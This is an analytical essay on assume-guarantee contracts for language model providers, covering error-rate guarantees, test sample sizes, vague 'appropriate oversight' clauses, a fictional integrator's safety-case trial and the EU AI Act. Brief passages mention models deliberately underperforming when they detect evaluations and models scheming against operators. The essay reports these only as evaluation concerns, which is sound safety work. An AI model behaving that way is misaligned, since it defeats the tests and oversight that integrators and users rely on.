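When the assumptions are widened, the set of behaviours that the promise must allow stays the same or grows. A promise that allows more behaviours is weaker, so the strongest available guarantee either stays the same or weakens.

The technical literature can give the opposite impression, because Incer and colleagues mostly write contracts in a canonical form in which G also includes everything outside A. As A grows, G shrinks and the guarantee seems to get stronger, but G loses only behaviours that it included only because they were outside A. Two guarantees can be compared fairly only on the deployments that both contracts cover.

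These definitions don't allow for occasional errors. A single harmful answer anywhere in A would break a promise of no harmful answers, and no provider of a language model could safely make that promise. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes contracts whose guarantee holds with a stated probability when the assumptions are true. If a provider promises one maximum error rate for every deployment in A, that rate has to cover the worst deployment, so adding deployments can only raise the rate or leave it unchanged.

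The loss comes from using a single figure for every deployment. A provider can avoid it by writing a separate contract for each class of deployment, but this brings other difficulties. A provider with only one contract has to decide how much that contract should assume.

### An illustrative example with four deployment classes

The figures in this example are illustrative. Customers use a model in four classes of deployment. The first is reviewed drafting, where a person checks each text before anyone relies on it. The second is customer chat, where answers go straight to the public. The third is decisions about people, such as ranking job applicants. The fourth is agents with write access, which can change files and records without approval.

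| Deployment class | Share of tasks | Harmful-error rate | Harmful errors per million tasks overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed drafting | 50% | 1 in 100,000 | 5 |
| Customer chat | 25% | 1 in 10,000 | 25 |
| Decisions about people | 15% | 1 in 2,000 | 75 |
| Agents with write access | 10% | 1 in 500 | 200 |

If the provider covers every class with one guarantee, it can promise no better than 1 harmful error in 500 tasks. If it covers only drafting and chat, it can promise 1 in 10,000 for 75 per cent of tasks. No class has the average rate, which the provider might be tempted to advertise, of 305 harmful errors per million tasks, or about 1 in 3,280. The rate for chat is about a third of that average, and the rate for agents is more than six times the average.

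Now suppose a retailer wants to build a customer chat product that causes at most one harmful error in 50,000 answers. Its own filter stops nine out of ten of the model's harmful errors, so it needs a model that makes no more than 1 in 5,000. (Contract theorists call this calculation a quotient: it takes the requirement for the whole system and the contracts of the existing parts, and gives the contract for the missing part.)

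The retailer can use the contract for drafting and chat, which leaves it a margin of two. The guarantee that covers every class is ten times too weak for the retailer's purpose, even though the model is good enough for its product. A contract for reviewed drafting alone would guarantee 1 in 100,000, but it would not apply to the retailer because nobody reviews its answers before customers see them.

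A firm that sells software for screening job applicants and also needs a harmful error rate of at most 1 in 5,000 cannot use any of these contracts. The model makes a harmful error in 1 of every 2,000 such decisions, and no choice of assumptions changes that rate while the product stays the same. The firm needs a better model or further checks of its own. If it needed only 1 in 3,000, it would wrongly conclude from the average error rate that the model was good enough.

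The average also depends on who the other customers are. If agents grew from 10 to 20 per cent of tasks and drafting shrank by the same amount, the average would worsen to about 1 in 2,000 without any change in the model.

Averages hide weak spots in real systems too. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested an object detector on a large set of driving images. It found about 65 per cent of the people in view across all conditions, and almost exactly the same share in clear daylight. They estimated that it found 25 per cent in fog at dawn or dusk. That figure rests on only 22 people, of whom the detector missed 17, and has a wide margin of uncertainty that the overall figure conceals. They suggest either keeping the detector out of such conditions or collecting more data there first, and a provider can treat a weak deployment class the same way.

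The wide contract still suits some customers. An integrator may be content with 1 in 500 if its agents work on a copy of its data and it can undo their mistakes. A provider should find out how many of its customers are in that position before assuming they all want the stronger promise.

### What the evidence costs

The example has so far taken the error rates as known, but in practice the provider must demonstrate them. Benveniste and colleagues point out that tests can disprove a claim that a component satisfies a contract but cannot prove it. Tests can, however, support a claim about a rate. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The provider wants enough tests that a model with rate p would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n ≈ 3/p, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.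 Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, give the exact version, in which n tests without a failure support a rate of at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95 per cent confidence.

A claim of 1 in 500 therefore takes about 1,500 tests without a failure, 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000, and 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000. The provider needs that many in each class, because performing well in drafting is not evidence of performing well in chat. In this example, supporting a stronger promise takes far more tests than supporting a wider one. Promising 1 in 10,000 for drafting and chat would take 60,000 tests, while promising 1 in 500 for all four classes would take 6,000.

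Many published tests are much smaller. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, discusses AdvBench, a public set of 520 prompts that test whether a model produces harmful output. Passing all 520 would support a harm rate below about 1 in 174. Kaur argues that such tests are adequate for common harms but fall short by several orders of magnitude for rare, catastrophic ones. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) reports that its method for turning written descriptions into engineering models succeeded in all 604 cases. It claims only what that result supports, a failure rate below about 0.5 per cent for the mixture of cases tested.

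The rule of three is also a hard test to pass. A model whose true error rate is 1 in 10,000 has only about a one in twenty chance of completing 30,000 tests without an error. The provider can claim a higher error rate than it believes the model has, or allow some errors and run more tests. For chat, it could claim 1 in 5,000, which is all the retailer needs. If it planned about 97,000 tests and accepted up to 12 harmful errors, a model with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would pass about four times in five. The provider must fix these numbers before testing. *Bellman Language Models* (2026), which uses the rule of three to decide when to stop collecting conversations, warns that the 95 per cent figure becomes approximate if one checks after every conversation.

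Someone must also judge the answers. A person who spent one minute on each of 300,000 answers would need 5,000 hours. An automatic grader is faster, but every harmful error it misses counts as a pass.

A provider can sometimes get the evidence it needs with fewer tests by using targeted attacks. Kaur gives a hypothetical attack that succeeds against an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and against an acceptable one 10 per cent of the time. One failure of this attack is as informative as about 4,400 passes on ordinary prompts in a category where the unsafe model does harm once in 1,000 requests. Such attacks help an assessor decide whether a model is unsafe or acceptable, but they do not measure how often the retailer's customers will receive a harmful answer. They therefore cannot replace sampling when the guarantee is about that rate.

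### Independence and representative sampling

The rule of three requires tests that are independent and drawn from the same distribution as real use. Both conditions are hard to meet with a language model.

Providers often generate test prompts by varying a smaller number of originals, and the model may fail on all versions of a question for the same reason. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that the failures of the language models it tested were concentrated on particular inputs. Suppose a provider rewords 3,000 questions a hundred times each to reach its 300,000 tests. If the model always gets either every version of a question right or every version wrong, the provider has run only 3,000 independent tests. Those support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000, when the provider wanted to claim 1 in 100,000.

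Agents add another kind of dependence, because each step depends on the one before. An agent that misreads a file name at the start may then make twenty wrong changes, which an assessor should not count as twenty separate tests. Bensalem and colleagues list estimating error rates from such dependent records as an open problem. Kaur adds that passing a test must be evidence that the model is safe, not that it has learned to pass, and that models can deliberately underperform when they detect an evaluation.

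Representative sampling is harder still, since the provider tests the model before it knows most of the deployments. Real use also changes, as it did in Claude's apps within a few months. According to *Bellman Language Models*, the count of clean conversations has to start again when the mix of tasks changes. Some users also look for mistakes. If one customer finds a wording that makes the retailer's chatbot promise an undeserved refund and posts it online, a request too rare to appear in any sample may start arriving hundreds of times a day.

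Tests can also misrepresent the rest of the product. Damera and colleagues simulated a warehouse robot whose camera and laser scanner locate people accurately only while the robot turns slowly. A steering program that turns the robot too fast can pass every test with an idealised stand-in for the sensors, then make the complete robot fail. A language model can similarly undermine its provider's assumptions. If the provider assumes that a person checks every answer, and tests this with attentive volunteers, it will not learn what happens when the model produces more answers than an office worker has time to read.

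A partial remedy is to make the test sample part of the contract. The provider publishes the mix of tasks, languages and users that it tested, states how far a deployment may depart from that mix, and guarantees the rate only within that limit. The contract then covers fewer deployments, but the integrator can check whether its own is covered by comparing its traffic with the published mix, and can ask for new tests if the two diverge.

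### Two ways a contract becomes empty

A provider that keeps adding assumptions to protect its guarantee may end up with one that covers nobody. *Composition and Merging of Assume-Guarantee Contracts Are Tensor Products* (2024) describes the extreme case, a contract that assumes the impossible and guarantees everything. Every component satisfies it, even a broken one, because no deployment can meet its assumptions. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) formally defines a contract as *compatible* if at least one environment meets its assumptions, so this contract is not compatible.

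A commercial model's assumptions must be realistic for its customers as well as pass the formal test. For example, a provider might guarantee a retailer's public chatbot on the assumption that no user ever tries to mislead it. This is logically possible, but it isn't true of any retailer's users. Assumptions can also be reasonable individually but hard to meet together. A hospital could keep every request under 500 words or include the patient's full record in every request, but it could rarely do both.

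A provider can build up an impressive record under a contract like this. Damera and colleagues, in scoring their robot, count a failure against a component only if the component's assumptions had held up to that point. If the assumptions had not held, they mark the result "vacuous". This is a fair way to assign responsibility for a single failure, but if nearly all of a provider's results are vacuous, a report of no violations means very little. The provider should publish the number of tests or deployments in which the assumptions held, along with the number of failures among them.

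A contract can also be empty because its assumptions are too vague for anyone to tell whether they are true. Mathematically, A is a set, and every behaviour is either in it or outside it. A phrase such as "appropriate human oversight" does not define a set. After an accident, the provider can say the oversight was not appropriate and the integrator can say it was, but neither could prove it from any record of what happened. The integrator therefore cannot discharge the assumption, so it cannot rely on the guarantee.

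A vague assumption is harder to notice than an impossible one, because almost every integrator will believe it complies. The provider can check for vagueness by giving two competent assessors the same description of a deployment and asking each separately whether the assumption holds. If they disagree and cannot name a fact that would settle the matter, the provider has to rewrite the assumption. "Appropriate human oversight" might become: "A trained employee compares each summary with the original before anyone acts on it, handles no more than 20 an hour, and records each correction." The provider would have to justify the limit of 20 with tests, and some integrators would find that they do not comply, but they would learn this before deployment.

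### A procedure for choosing the width

A provider can choose the width of a contract in the following order, which puts customers' needs before the wording.

1. **Ask integrators what error rate they need.** An integrator can calculate this from the limit for its whole product and the errors that its other safeguards catch, as the retailer did.

2. **Estimate the error rate in each deployment class and rank the classes from best to worst.** A small trial is enough at this stage. If a class contains very different deployments, the provider should split it before going on.

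3. **Add classes until the next one would make the guarantee too weak for the customers it is meant to serve.** In the example, adding decisions about people would raise coverage from 75 to 90 per cent of tasks but weaken the promise to 1 in 2,000, and the retailer could no longer use it. If most customers can accept 1 in 500, the provider should cover all four classes.

4. **Reduce the claim to what the provider can afford to test.** A well-supported 1 in 5,000 for chat is worth more to the retailer than an untested 1 in 10,000. If even the reduced claim costs too much, the provider should leave the class unassured.

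5. **Write down each assumption with a way to check it.** *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which deals with limits on what AI agents may do, raises three questions that are useful here: how someone can establish the assumption for a particular deployment, who takes responsibility for it, and what happens if it fails. An assumption without an answer to all three is not ready for a customer.

6. **Try the complete list on real deployments.** The provider should find at least one integrator in each covered class that meets every assumption at once, and have two assessors check that deployment separately. If no integrator qualifies, the provider has to relax an assumption and test the model again under the looser condition.

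7. **State what would end the guarantee.** The contract should name the model version, the range of traffic covered and the changes that require new tests. It should also say whether each remaining use is unassured or forbidden.

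## How vague assumptions pass responsibility to integrators

A provider that follows this procedure has to pay for tests, tell some customers that they do not qualify, and publish an error rate that anyone can quote against it. A less careful competitor can avoid all of this by writing "appropriate human oversight". Critics of such wording say that providers benefit from passing responsibility to integrators.

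### The incentive for vagueness

Suppose two providers with equally good models compete for an insurer that wants to draft letters about claims. One provider states that an employee must read every letter alongside the claim file, at no more than 15 letters an hour. The other asks for appropriate human oversight. The insurer sends 30,000 letters a month, so the first provider's terms require 2,000 hours of reading a month, or about 13 full-time employees. The second provider doesn't specify any staffing. An insurer that compares costs may well choose the second provider because its offer leaves out the cost of review, even though both models make the same errors and need the same supervision.

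The wording matters again when something goes wrong. Suppose a letter wrongly tells a customer that her policy has lapsed. Under the precise offer, the insurer's records show whether somebody read the letter and at what pace. If the insurer met the conditions and such errors are more frequent than the provider promised, the provider can hardly dispute that the guarantee has failed. Under the vague offer, the provider can argue that the oversight was not appropriate because an error reached a customer. By that reasoning, every harmful error that gets through proves that the integrator did not meet the condition. A court might reject the argument, but a small integrator has to consider the cost of going to court.

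The provider also has to keep precise wording up to date. The limit of 15 letters an hour depends on tests of one version of the model, so the provider has to repeat them when the model changes, whereas it can leave the word "appropriate" unchanged in every release.

The integrator then faces the same choice with its own customers. If the hospital software firm from the earlier example cannot tell what the provider's condition requires, it can copy the phrase into its own terms and leave the hospital to interpret it. The hospital can then copy it into a staff policy, which leaves the interpretation to a nurse, who knows less about the model than anyone else in the chain. Railway engineers also pass conditions down to the operator, but a condition such as a maximum cable length is still specific when the operator receives it.

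This incentive has limits. A precise condition gives the provider a strong defence against a customer who ignored it. If the insurer's staff approved 60 letters an hour, the provider only has to produce the records. Vague wording helps a provider most against customers who took reasonable care. A buyer with its own safety engineers may also distrust an offer with no real conditions.

### Innocent reasons for vague wording

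An incentive does not prove that any provider writes vaguely on purpose. Ordinary difficulties can produce the same wording.

Providers cannot foresee every use, as the example of GPT-3 showed, so they have good reason to leave unknown uses unassured. That reason hardly applies to uses they advertise, such as reviewing contracts, because they have already foreseen them.

Confidentiality is a better reason for some omissions than for others. A public list of the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) allows developers to leave such vulnerabilities out of public documents, especially if auditors can see them. A provider could also show the vulnerabilities to an integrator under a confidentiality agreement. But a limit on how many letters a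 person reviews in an hour reveals nothing about the model's design or training data, so confidentiality doesn't explain why a provider would leave it out.

Sometimes the provider does not know the risks itself. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a Microsoft-funded research project, gives three reasons why the users of an AI system may be unaware of its risks. Suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. And some risks arise only when the products of several suppliers interact. A provider that has not tested a use, or cannot test it alone, should say so. The integrator would then at least know to do its own testing, which it would not learn from a phrase like "appropriate oversight".

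Frequent updates make any detailed statement go out of date, but a provider can deal with this by naming the model version and giving the guarantee an expiry date.

Usage policies also let a provider suspend an account when somebody finds a new way to cause harm, and broad wording suits that purpose. A narrow rule against one kind of fraud would encourage people to try another. But broad wording causes problems when the usage policy is the only document that mentions human oversight, because the integrator then has to use it as a safety manual.

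### Clauses from four providers

Providers revise their policies often, so an integrator has to check the version in force when it signs. The clauses below come from versions dated 2024 and 2025.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers from providing tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". An integrator can easily use a public register to confirm that a doctor or lawyer is licensed, but not that their involvement was appropriate. A doctor might approve the design of the product once, check one answer in a hundred, or read every answer before the patient does. These arrangements differ enormously in cost and safety, yet an integrator could defend any of them under the clause.

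The same policies forbid automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, housing and credit "without human review". This condition is easier to check, since a log can show that a person approved each decision. But an integrator can satisfy it without achieving much, because a recruiter who accepts 300 rankings in an hour has in some sense reviewed them. A checkable condition can still be too lax, and a provider needs test results to know how strict to make it.

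Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 is more specific. For consumer products that give advice in areas such as law, healthcare and insurance, "a qualified professional in that field must review the content or decision" before the integrator releases it. The integrator could therefore show an assessor the reviewer's qualification and a log showing that each approval came before release. The integrator still decides how quickly and thoroughly the review is done, but two assessors would probably agree in most cases on whether the integrator had complied.

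Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy of December 2024 prohibits customers from making automated decisions that seriously harm people's rights in high-risk areas if they do so "without human supervision". Supervision could mean approving each decision or watching a screen of daily totals. An integrator could name a supervisor, show that this person can stop the system, and produce a record of past interventions. One assessor might accept that as supervision while another might insist on approval of each decision, and nothing in the clause would settle the disagreement.

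In the model card for Llama 3.1, the short technical description that accompanies the model, Meta tells developers to perform "safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications". An integrator could show a test report, but the instruction doesn't specify how many tests to run, which harms to test for or what counts as a pass. Meta is clear, however, that integrators have to do the work. Because it published the model's weights in 2024, they can also keep one version indefinitely and test it as much as their budgets allow, which customers of a closed model can't do.

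An integrator that meets any of these clauses gains permission to use the model, or in Meta's case has followed advice, but gets no promise about how often the model will be wrong, which is a more basic gap. Even Anthropic's clause, the clearest of them, therefore supplies only the assumption half of an assume-guarantee contract.

### Rewriting "appropriate human oversight"

A provider can supply the missing half along with a better assumption. Suppose the insurer's contract begins, "The customer shall ensure appropriate human oversight of the model's output." The provider could replace that sentence with the following terms, where all figures are illustrative.

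> Before a letter leaves the company, an employee who has passed the provider's training test reads it alongside the claim file. No employee reviews more than 15 letters an hour. The reviewer can correct or stop any letter without a manager's approval. Each quarter the integrator adds 100 letters with known errors to the queue, and the reviewers catch at least 96 of them. The integrator records the reviewer, the time and any changes for every letter. If these conditions hold, no more than 1 in 50,000 letters sent will contain a harmful error.

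As with the retailer's filter, the provider combines a tested rate of 1 harmful error in 5,000 drafts with an assumption that reviewers catch at least nine errors out of ten. The integrator tests the assumption about reviewers with the planted letters. A team that caught only 90 per cent of errors would find 96 or more out of 100 in about one test in 40, so a pass is reasonable evidence that the team is better than that. The planted errors must resemble the model's real ones, however, because a team that catches misspelt names may still miss invented policy clauses.

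The insurer can check its side of the contract every quarter, but checking the provider's side would take much longer. At 30,000 letters a month, a rate of 1 in 50,000 amounts to about seven harmful letters a year, and the insurer may never hear about some of them. The provider therefore needs to run its own large test, and an integrator should ask to see the results.

In exchange, the provider can no longer argue after an accident that the oversight must have been inadequate, because the records may show that the insurer did everything the provider asked. It also loses customers who cannot afford 13 reviewers, and it has to test again before moving the insurer to a new model. Finally, it discloses that its model makes a harmful error in one draft out of 5,000, which competitors without published rates will readily cite.

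A provider may reasonably refuse to do this for every customer. It could offer the terms only for claims letters and give no assurance about the insurer's other uses.

### The cost of repeating the same tests

When a provider doesn't supply evidence, each integrator has to produce its own or go without. As an illustration, a provider might be able to test its model thoroughly, once, for €2 million. If it doesn't, and 400 integrators each spend €50,000 on their own tests, they spend €20 million in total.

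The integrators also get weaker evidence for their money. If running and judging one test costs €5, an integrator's €50,000 pays for 10,000 tests. By the rule of three, passing all of them supports an error rate below about 1 in 3,300. The provider's €2 million pays for 400,000 tests. Even if the provider divides them equally among four deployment classes, passing them all supports a rate below about 1 in 33,000 in each class. The integrators together run ten times as many tests as the provider would, but they don't combine the results. An integrator that finds a fault has little reason to tell its competitors, so several others may pay to find the same fault again.

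The integrator still has to do some of the work, because the provider cannot find out whether the insurer's employees are attentive or its claim files are up to date. Suppose each integrator spends €10,000 of its budget on such checks. With central testing, the provider then spends €2 million and the integrators spend €4 million in total, which still saves €14 million. The integrators' combined savings cover the cost of the provider's test once 50 of them rely on it.

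The provider may struggle to recover its €2 million by charging each of the 400 integrators €5,000 for the evidence, even though each would save €40,000. It has to spend the money before it knows how many will pay, and an integrator can't easily judge the quality of the tests before buying. It is also possible that most integrators never spend the €50,000. If only 40 of them do, their combined spending is €2 million, the same as the provider's, so central testing appears to save nothing. The other 360 products go on sale without any testing. In that case the provider's evidence would mainly add safety rather than save money, and the provider's sales staff might never hear a customer ask for it.

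### The RobotCorp trial

In a trial published in August 2026, Barrett and colleagues took the role of an integrator that wants to reuse a provider's evidence. Their fictional company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work beside people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants software developers to use a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. The company already has a safety case for code written by people, but it needs to show that the agent would not add an unacceptable risk, either by mistake or by scheming (pursuing harmful aims while hiding them from its operators). It has to keep the risk of physical injury very low and financial harm from faulty code below $10 million.

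A team of four worked on the problem for 12 weeks, with support from a research leader and the developer of the method they were testing. Their backgrounds were in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy. Some played the experts who wrote the safety argument, and others played the executive who had to decide. They chose Gemini 2.5 because Google DeepMind had published a safety case for it in 2025, arguing that the model could not scheme well enough to cause severe harm. The team examined whether RobotCorp could use that safety case as a ready-made part of its own, as a plant engineer uses the safety manual of a pressure sensor.

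RobotCorp could make little use of the argument, for three reasons. First, Google DeepMind had made the claim only for deployments inside Google, where it could assume that its own oversight was in place and worked well. Second, the threshold for severe harm was far too high. An earlier review, led by one of the trial's authors, had taken severe harm to mean more than $1 billion, 100 times RobotCorp's limit. Third, some objections to the argument, from its own authors and from the reviewers, were unresolved.

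The assumption about oversight matters most here. Barrett and colleagues argue that a document presented as proof of what the model cannot do actually depended on how Google supervises the model. They write, "A customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". If a provider's safety argument depends on its staff and monitoring, an integrator needs a description of both so it can match them or find substitutes.

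The team narrowed its plan from general use of the model across the company to a coding agent for product developers. It then replaced the decision to deploy with a decision about whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence. The draft safety case covered three months, and if the model version changed, the agent would lose permission to add code until the company had checked the new version.

Barrett and colleagues want providers to supply three kinds of document with a model. The first would state the conditions under which a safety claim holds and what the integrator must do, like the application conditions in railway signalling. The second would describe the known ways the model fails or can be attacked, with enough reliability data for the integrator to judge how much each one matters. The third would report capability tests in a form that helps the integrator estimate what the model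 could do if it worked against its users. The test results would cover one identified configuration, so the integrator would know when they no longer applied.

The trial is weak evidence about what real integrators experience, and it doesn't show that Google worded anything vaguely. RobotCorp does not exist, the team had no real test results for the safeguards, and its main aim was to try out a method for recording how well decision-makers understand a system. Google DeepMind had also never offered its safety case to customers as a component document. The trial does show in detail what a competent integrator would look for and not find in one of the few published safety cases for a leading model.

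### What providers disclose to integrators

A broader survey, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, 36 of which concern what happens after the model leaves the developer. The average total fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect stricter and partly new indicators, and the set of companies also changed.

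Companies scored much higher on publishing rules and advice than on reporting how their models are used in practice. All 13 published which uses they permit, restrict and prohibit. They averaged 75 per cent on guidance for responsible use and measures that downstream developers can take against misuse and attacks, and seven received full marks. They averaged 25 per cent on data about how people use the models and 29 per cent on information about who uses them and with what effect. An integrator needs the usage data to judge whether its own deployment resembles the ones the provider has experience with.

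The evidence behind safety claims was also hard to check. No company published enough code and prompts for outsiders to repeat its tests of the model's safeguards, and none adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with the model's training data. A model trained on the test questions may score better on them than on an integrator's own task.

The index does not measure whether an integrator can check a provider's assumptions. One indicator is whether the developer provides documentation for responsible use, and a document full of phrases like "appropriate oversight" could presumably satisfy it. High scores for downstream guidance therefore do not rule out vague assumptions.

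The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, and IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. Business customers do not seem to have punished these companies for disclosing more, which counts against a simple version of the incentive argument. But one company that declined to take part told Wan and colleagues that this kind of transparency was unsuitable for companies that sell to businesses. The business-focused companies' lead was especially clear for training data and other resources used to build the model, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), so it is weaker evidence of their willingness to state conditions of use.

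*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes the gap from the integrator's side in a banking case study. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with compliance staff and developers at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to draw up questions for a company that builds a language model into a system for ranking job applicants. One question is whether the company has identified errors that a third party's system could cause. For instance, a provider's update might change how the model scores applicants. The company could answer with evidence of version control, a fallback and monitoring for unusual results. If the model is openly available, the company could also test each change before using it.

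For a closed model, many of the answers depend on what the provider is willing to share. Punzi and colleagues point out that EU rules entitle regulators to a fuller technical file than integrators receive, including the reasons for the main design choices and the assumptions behind them. An integrator would want to compare these with its own product. The study examined a simplified system rather than a live one, and it does not report that Intesa Sanpaolo asked a provider for information and was refused. Still, specialists at the bank, one of the largest in Europe, helped write this paper about how little an integrator can find out.

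### The argument that integrators know their own context

Providers can reasonably reply that by writing "appropriate" they defer to the judgement of the integrator, which knows its own staff, customers and working methods. A provider that prescribed 15 letters an hour for every insurer would often be wrong, because one company may send two-line acknowledgements while another sends ten-page refusals. British safety regulation leaves operators to decide how to meet a goal for the same reason.

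Reed and colleagues support half of the reply. They write that the user of an AI system best understands how they will use it, and therefore the consequences if it fails, but may not know the limitations and failure modes that someone further up the supply chain has identified. The company that adapts the model is often smaller and less technically capable than its developer. The insurer knows that a wrong refusal could leave a family without money, but not whether the model is more likely to misread long claim files than short ones, so it cannot tell its reviewers where to look.

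Research on AI supply chains suggests that this division of knowledge also weakens people's sense of responsibility. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company in the chain can no longer see who else is involved or what they do. A legal review of the paper, published on Jotwell, concludes that there is often no single organisation one can legitimately hold accountable for the result. The hospital in the earlier example can see the software firm but may not know which model the firm uses this month.

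Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, found something similar inside development teams. They interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities about the questions in responsible AI guidelines. Many of the engineers thought these questions were outside their power, ability or responsibility. Some assumed that the person before or after them in the chain would deal with the questions. In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researchers blame the habit of building software from modules. An engineer who uses a module needs to know only how to connect it, which makes large systems manageable but scatters the knowledge needed to take responsibility for the whole.

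Twenty-seven interviews cannot show how common this attitude is, and the engineers were not discussing contracts for language models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) notes that researchers have documented relatively little about the relationships between companies in these chains. But the interviews suggest that vague wording could persist without anyone intending to avoid responsibility. The provider's engineers may believe that the integrator will decide what oversight is appropriate, while the integrator's engineers may believe that the provider would have mentioned anything important.

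Barrett, Newman and colleagues sensibly propose that an organisation should take on a risk-management task if it has enough information or ability to do something useful, or substantially more than others in the chain. In the insurance example, the provider should say which errors the model makes, how often it makes them, and what share the reviewers must catch. The insurer should decide how to catch them, perhaps with 13 readers, or with fewer readers and a program that compares each letter with the policy database. The provider would drop the limit of 15 letters an hour and keep the test with planted errors.

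A condition of this kind lets the integrator use its knowledge, and an assessor can still check whether the condition is met. The argument from context is therefore a good reason to specify a result instead of a method, but it does not justify omitting both. Where a risk appears only in the finished product, as when the insurer's database feeds the model outdated policies, the provider can fairly leave the whole task to the integrator, as long as it tells the integrator.

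### Whether large buyers or insurers can correct this

A bank or government department can refuse to sign until a provider defines its terms, because it has lawyers, engineers and enough business to offer. But the definitions it obtains may stay in a confidential contract that the other 399 integrators cannot read. Large buyers can also test models themselves, so they have less need of the provider's evidence. And they may want something other than a more precise guarantee, as the Pentagon did when it demanded wider permission from Anthropic.

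Even large customers may have less power than their size suggests. Punzi and colleagues observe that providers of general-purpose models have know-how, computing resources and bargaining power that integrators typically cannot match. Switching providers is also difficult. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, by Hopkins, Struckman and colleagues, points to a lack of modularity and redundancy in AI supply chains. An integrator that has adjusted its prompts, filters and tests to one model would have to redo much of that work for another, and the new provider's terms might be no clearer.

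The 400 integrators would do better to act together. Each could pay €5,000 towards the €2 million test and have an independent laboratory run it. They would need the provider to keep the tested version available and would have to deal with competitors who waited for the results without paying. Shared contract terms would cost less. A group of public buyers in the EU has drafted model clauses for purchasing AI, with support from the European Commission. The EU's AI Act also provides for voluntary model terms between integrators and their suppliers, but according to Punzi and colleagues, the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising general-purpose models, has not yet published them. A standard clause helps only if it requires something checkable, since all 400 contracts could otherwise contain the same vague sentence.

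Insurers have a stronger reason to demand evidence, because they pay for the losses and see claims from many integrators. In the 1890s, American fire insurers helped finance the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical products once on behalf of everyone who might buy or insure them. An insurer today could offer a lower premium to an integrator whose provider supplies tested conditions, and could ask for the quarterly results of checks with planted errors before renewing the policy.

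So far, insurers have also had the easier option of using Verisk's exclusions. A fault in one popular model could cause losses for hundreds of integrators in the same week, so an insurer cannot rely on customers without losses to offset those with them. The performance policies that Armilla helps to sell do depend on an assessment, but each assessment covers only one integrator's system. To replace the 400 separate tests, an insurer would have to assess the model itself, which would require the provider's cooperation.

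## What the law makes of a broad purpose and an exclusion clause

Legislators can compel the cooperation that buyers and insurers have to bargain for, and the EU's AI Act partly does so. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and whether a product falls under them depends mainly on what its provider intends it for. That test is hard to apply to a product sold for almost any use. Since 2021, lawmakers, trade associations and researchers have argued about whether the provider of such a product can avoid those duties by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms.

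### Models and systems in the AI Act

How the law treats a broad purpose and an exclusion clause depends on whether a company sells a model or a system. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that the Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A company that sells access to its model through an API supplies a model. If it also adds a chat window and sells subscriptions to employers, it supplies a system as well. The Act calls this a general-purpose AI system if it can serve a variety of purposes, and only a system can be high-risk.

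According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the system conforms to the Act, affix the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. An organisation that only uses the system is a deployer and has lighter duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee it and telling those affected about it.

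The Act uses "provider" for both the company that supplies a model and the company that supplies a system, and one company can be both. An integrator that sells a recruitment product under its own name is the provider of that system, even if another company developed the model.

### The exclusion clause of 2022

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 had no rules for general-purpose AI. It set requirements for high-risk systems, which it defined by their use. Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI” in the EU’s AI Act* that this effectively exempted a developer whose product had no predetermined use. Such a developer would have become responsible only if it significantly adapted the product for a high-risk use.

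In 2022 the Council, which represents member state governments, was working on a text of the Act that would cover general-purpose AI. BSA (2022), a software trade association, led ten industry groups in urging the EU to reject this. They argued that it would overturn the Act's risk-based approach, place "virtually impossible" obligations on low-risk AI and severely affect open-source development. BusinessEurope (2022) warned that Europe would lose access to systems that use general-purpose AI in high-risk areas.

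The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022 (*General Approach on AI Act*, Council of the EU, 2022). Article 4b of that text covered every general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Its provider would have had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, which the Commission was to adapt for general-purpose AI within 18 months of the law's entry into force. Where those requirements referred to a system's intended purpose, Article 4b substituted its possible use as a high-risk system, which openly made capability the test.

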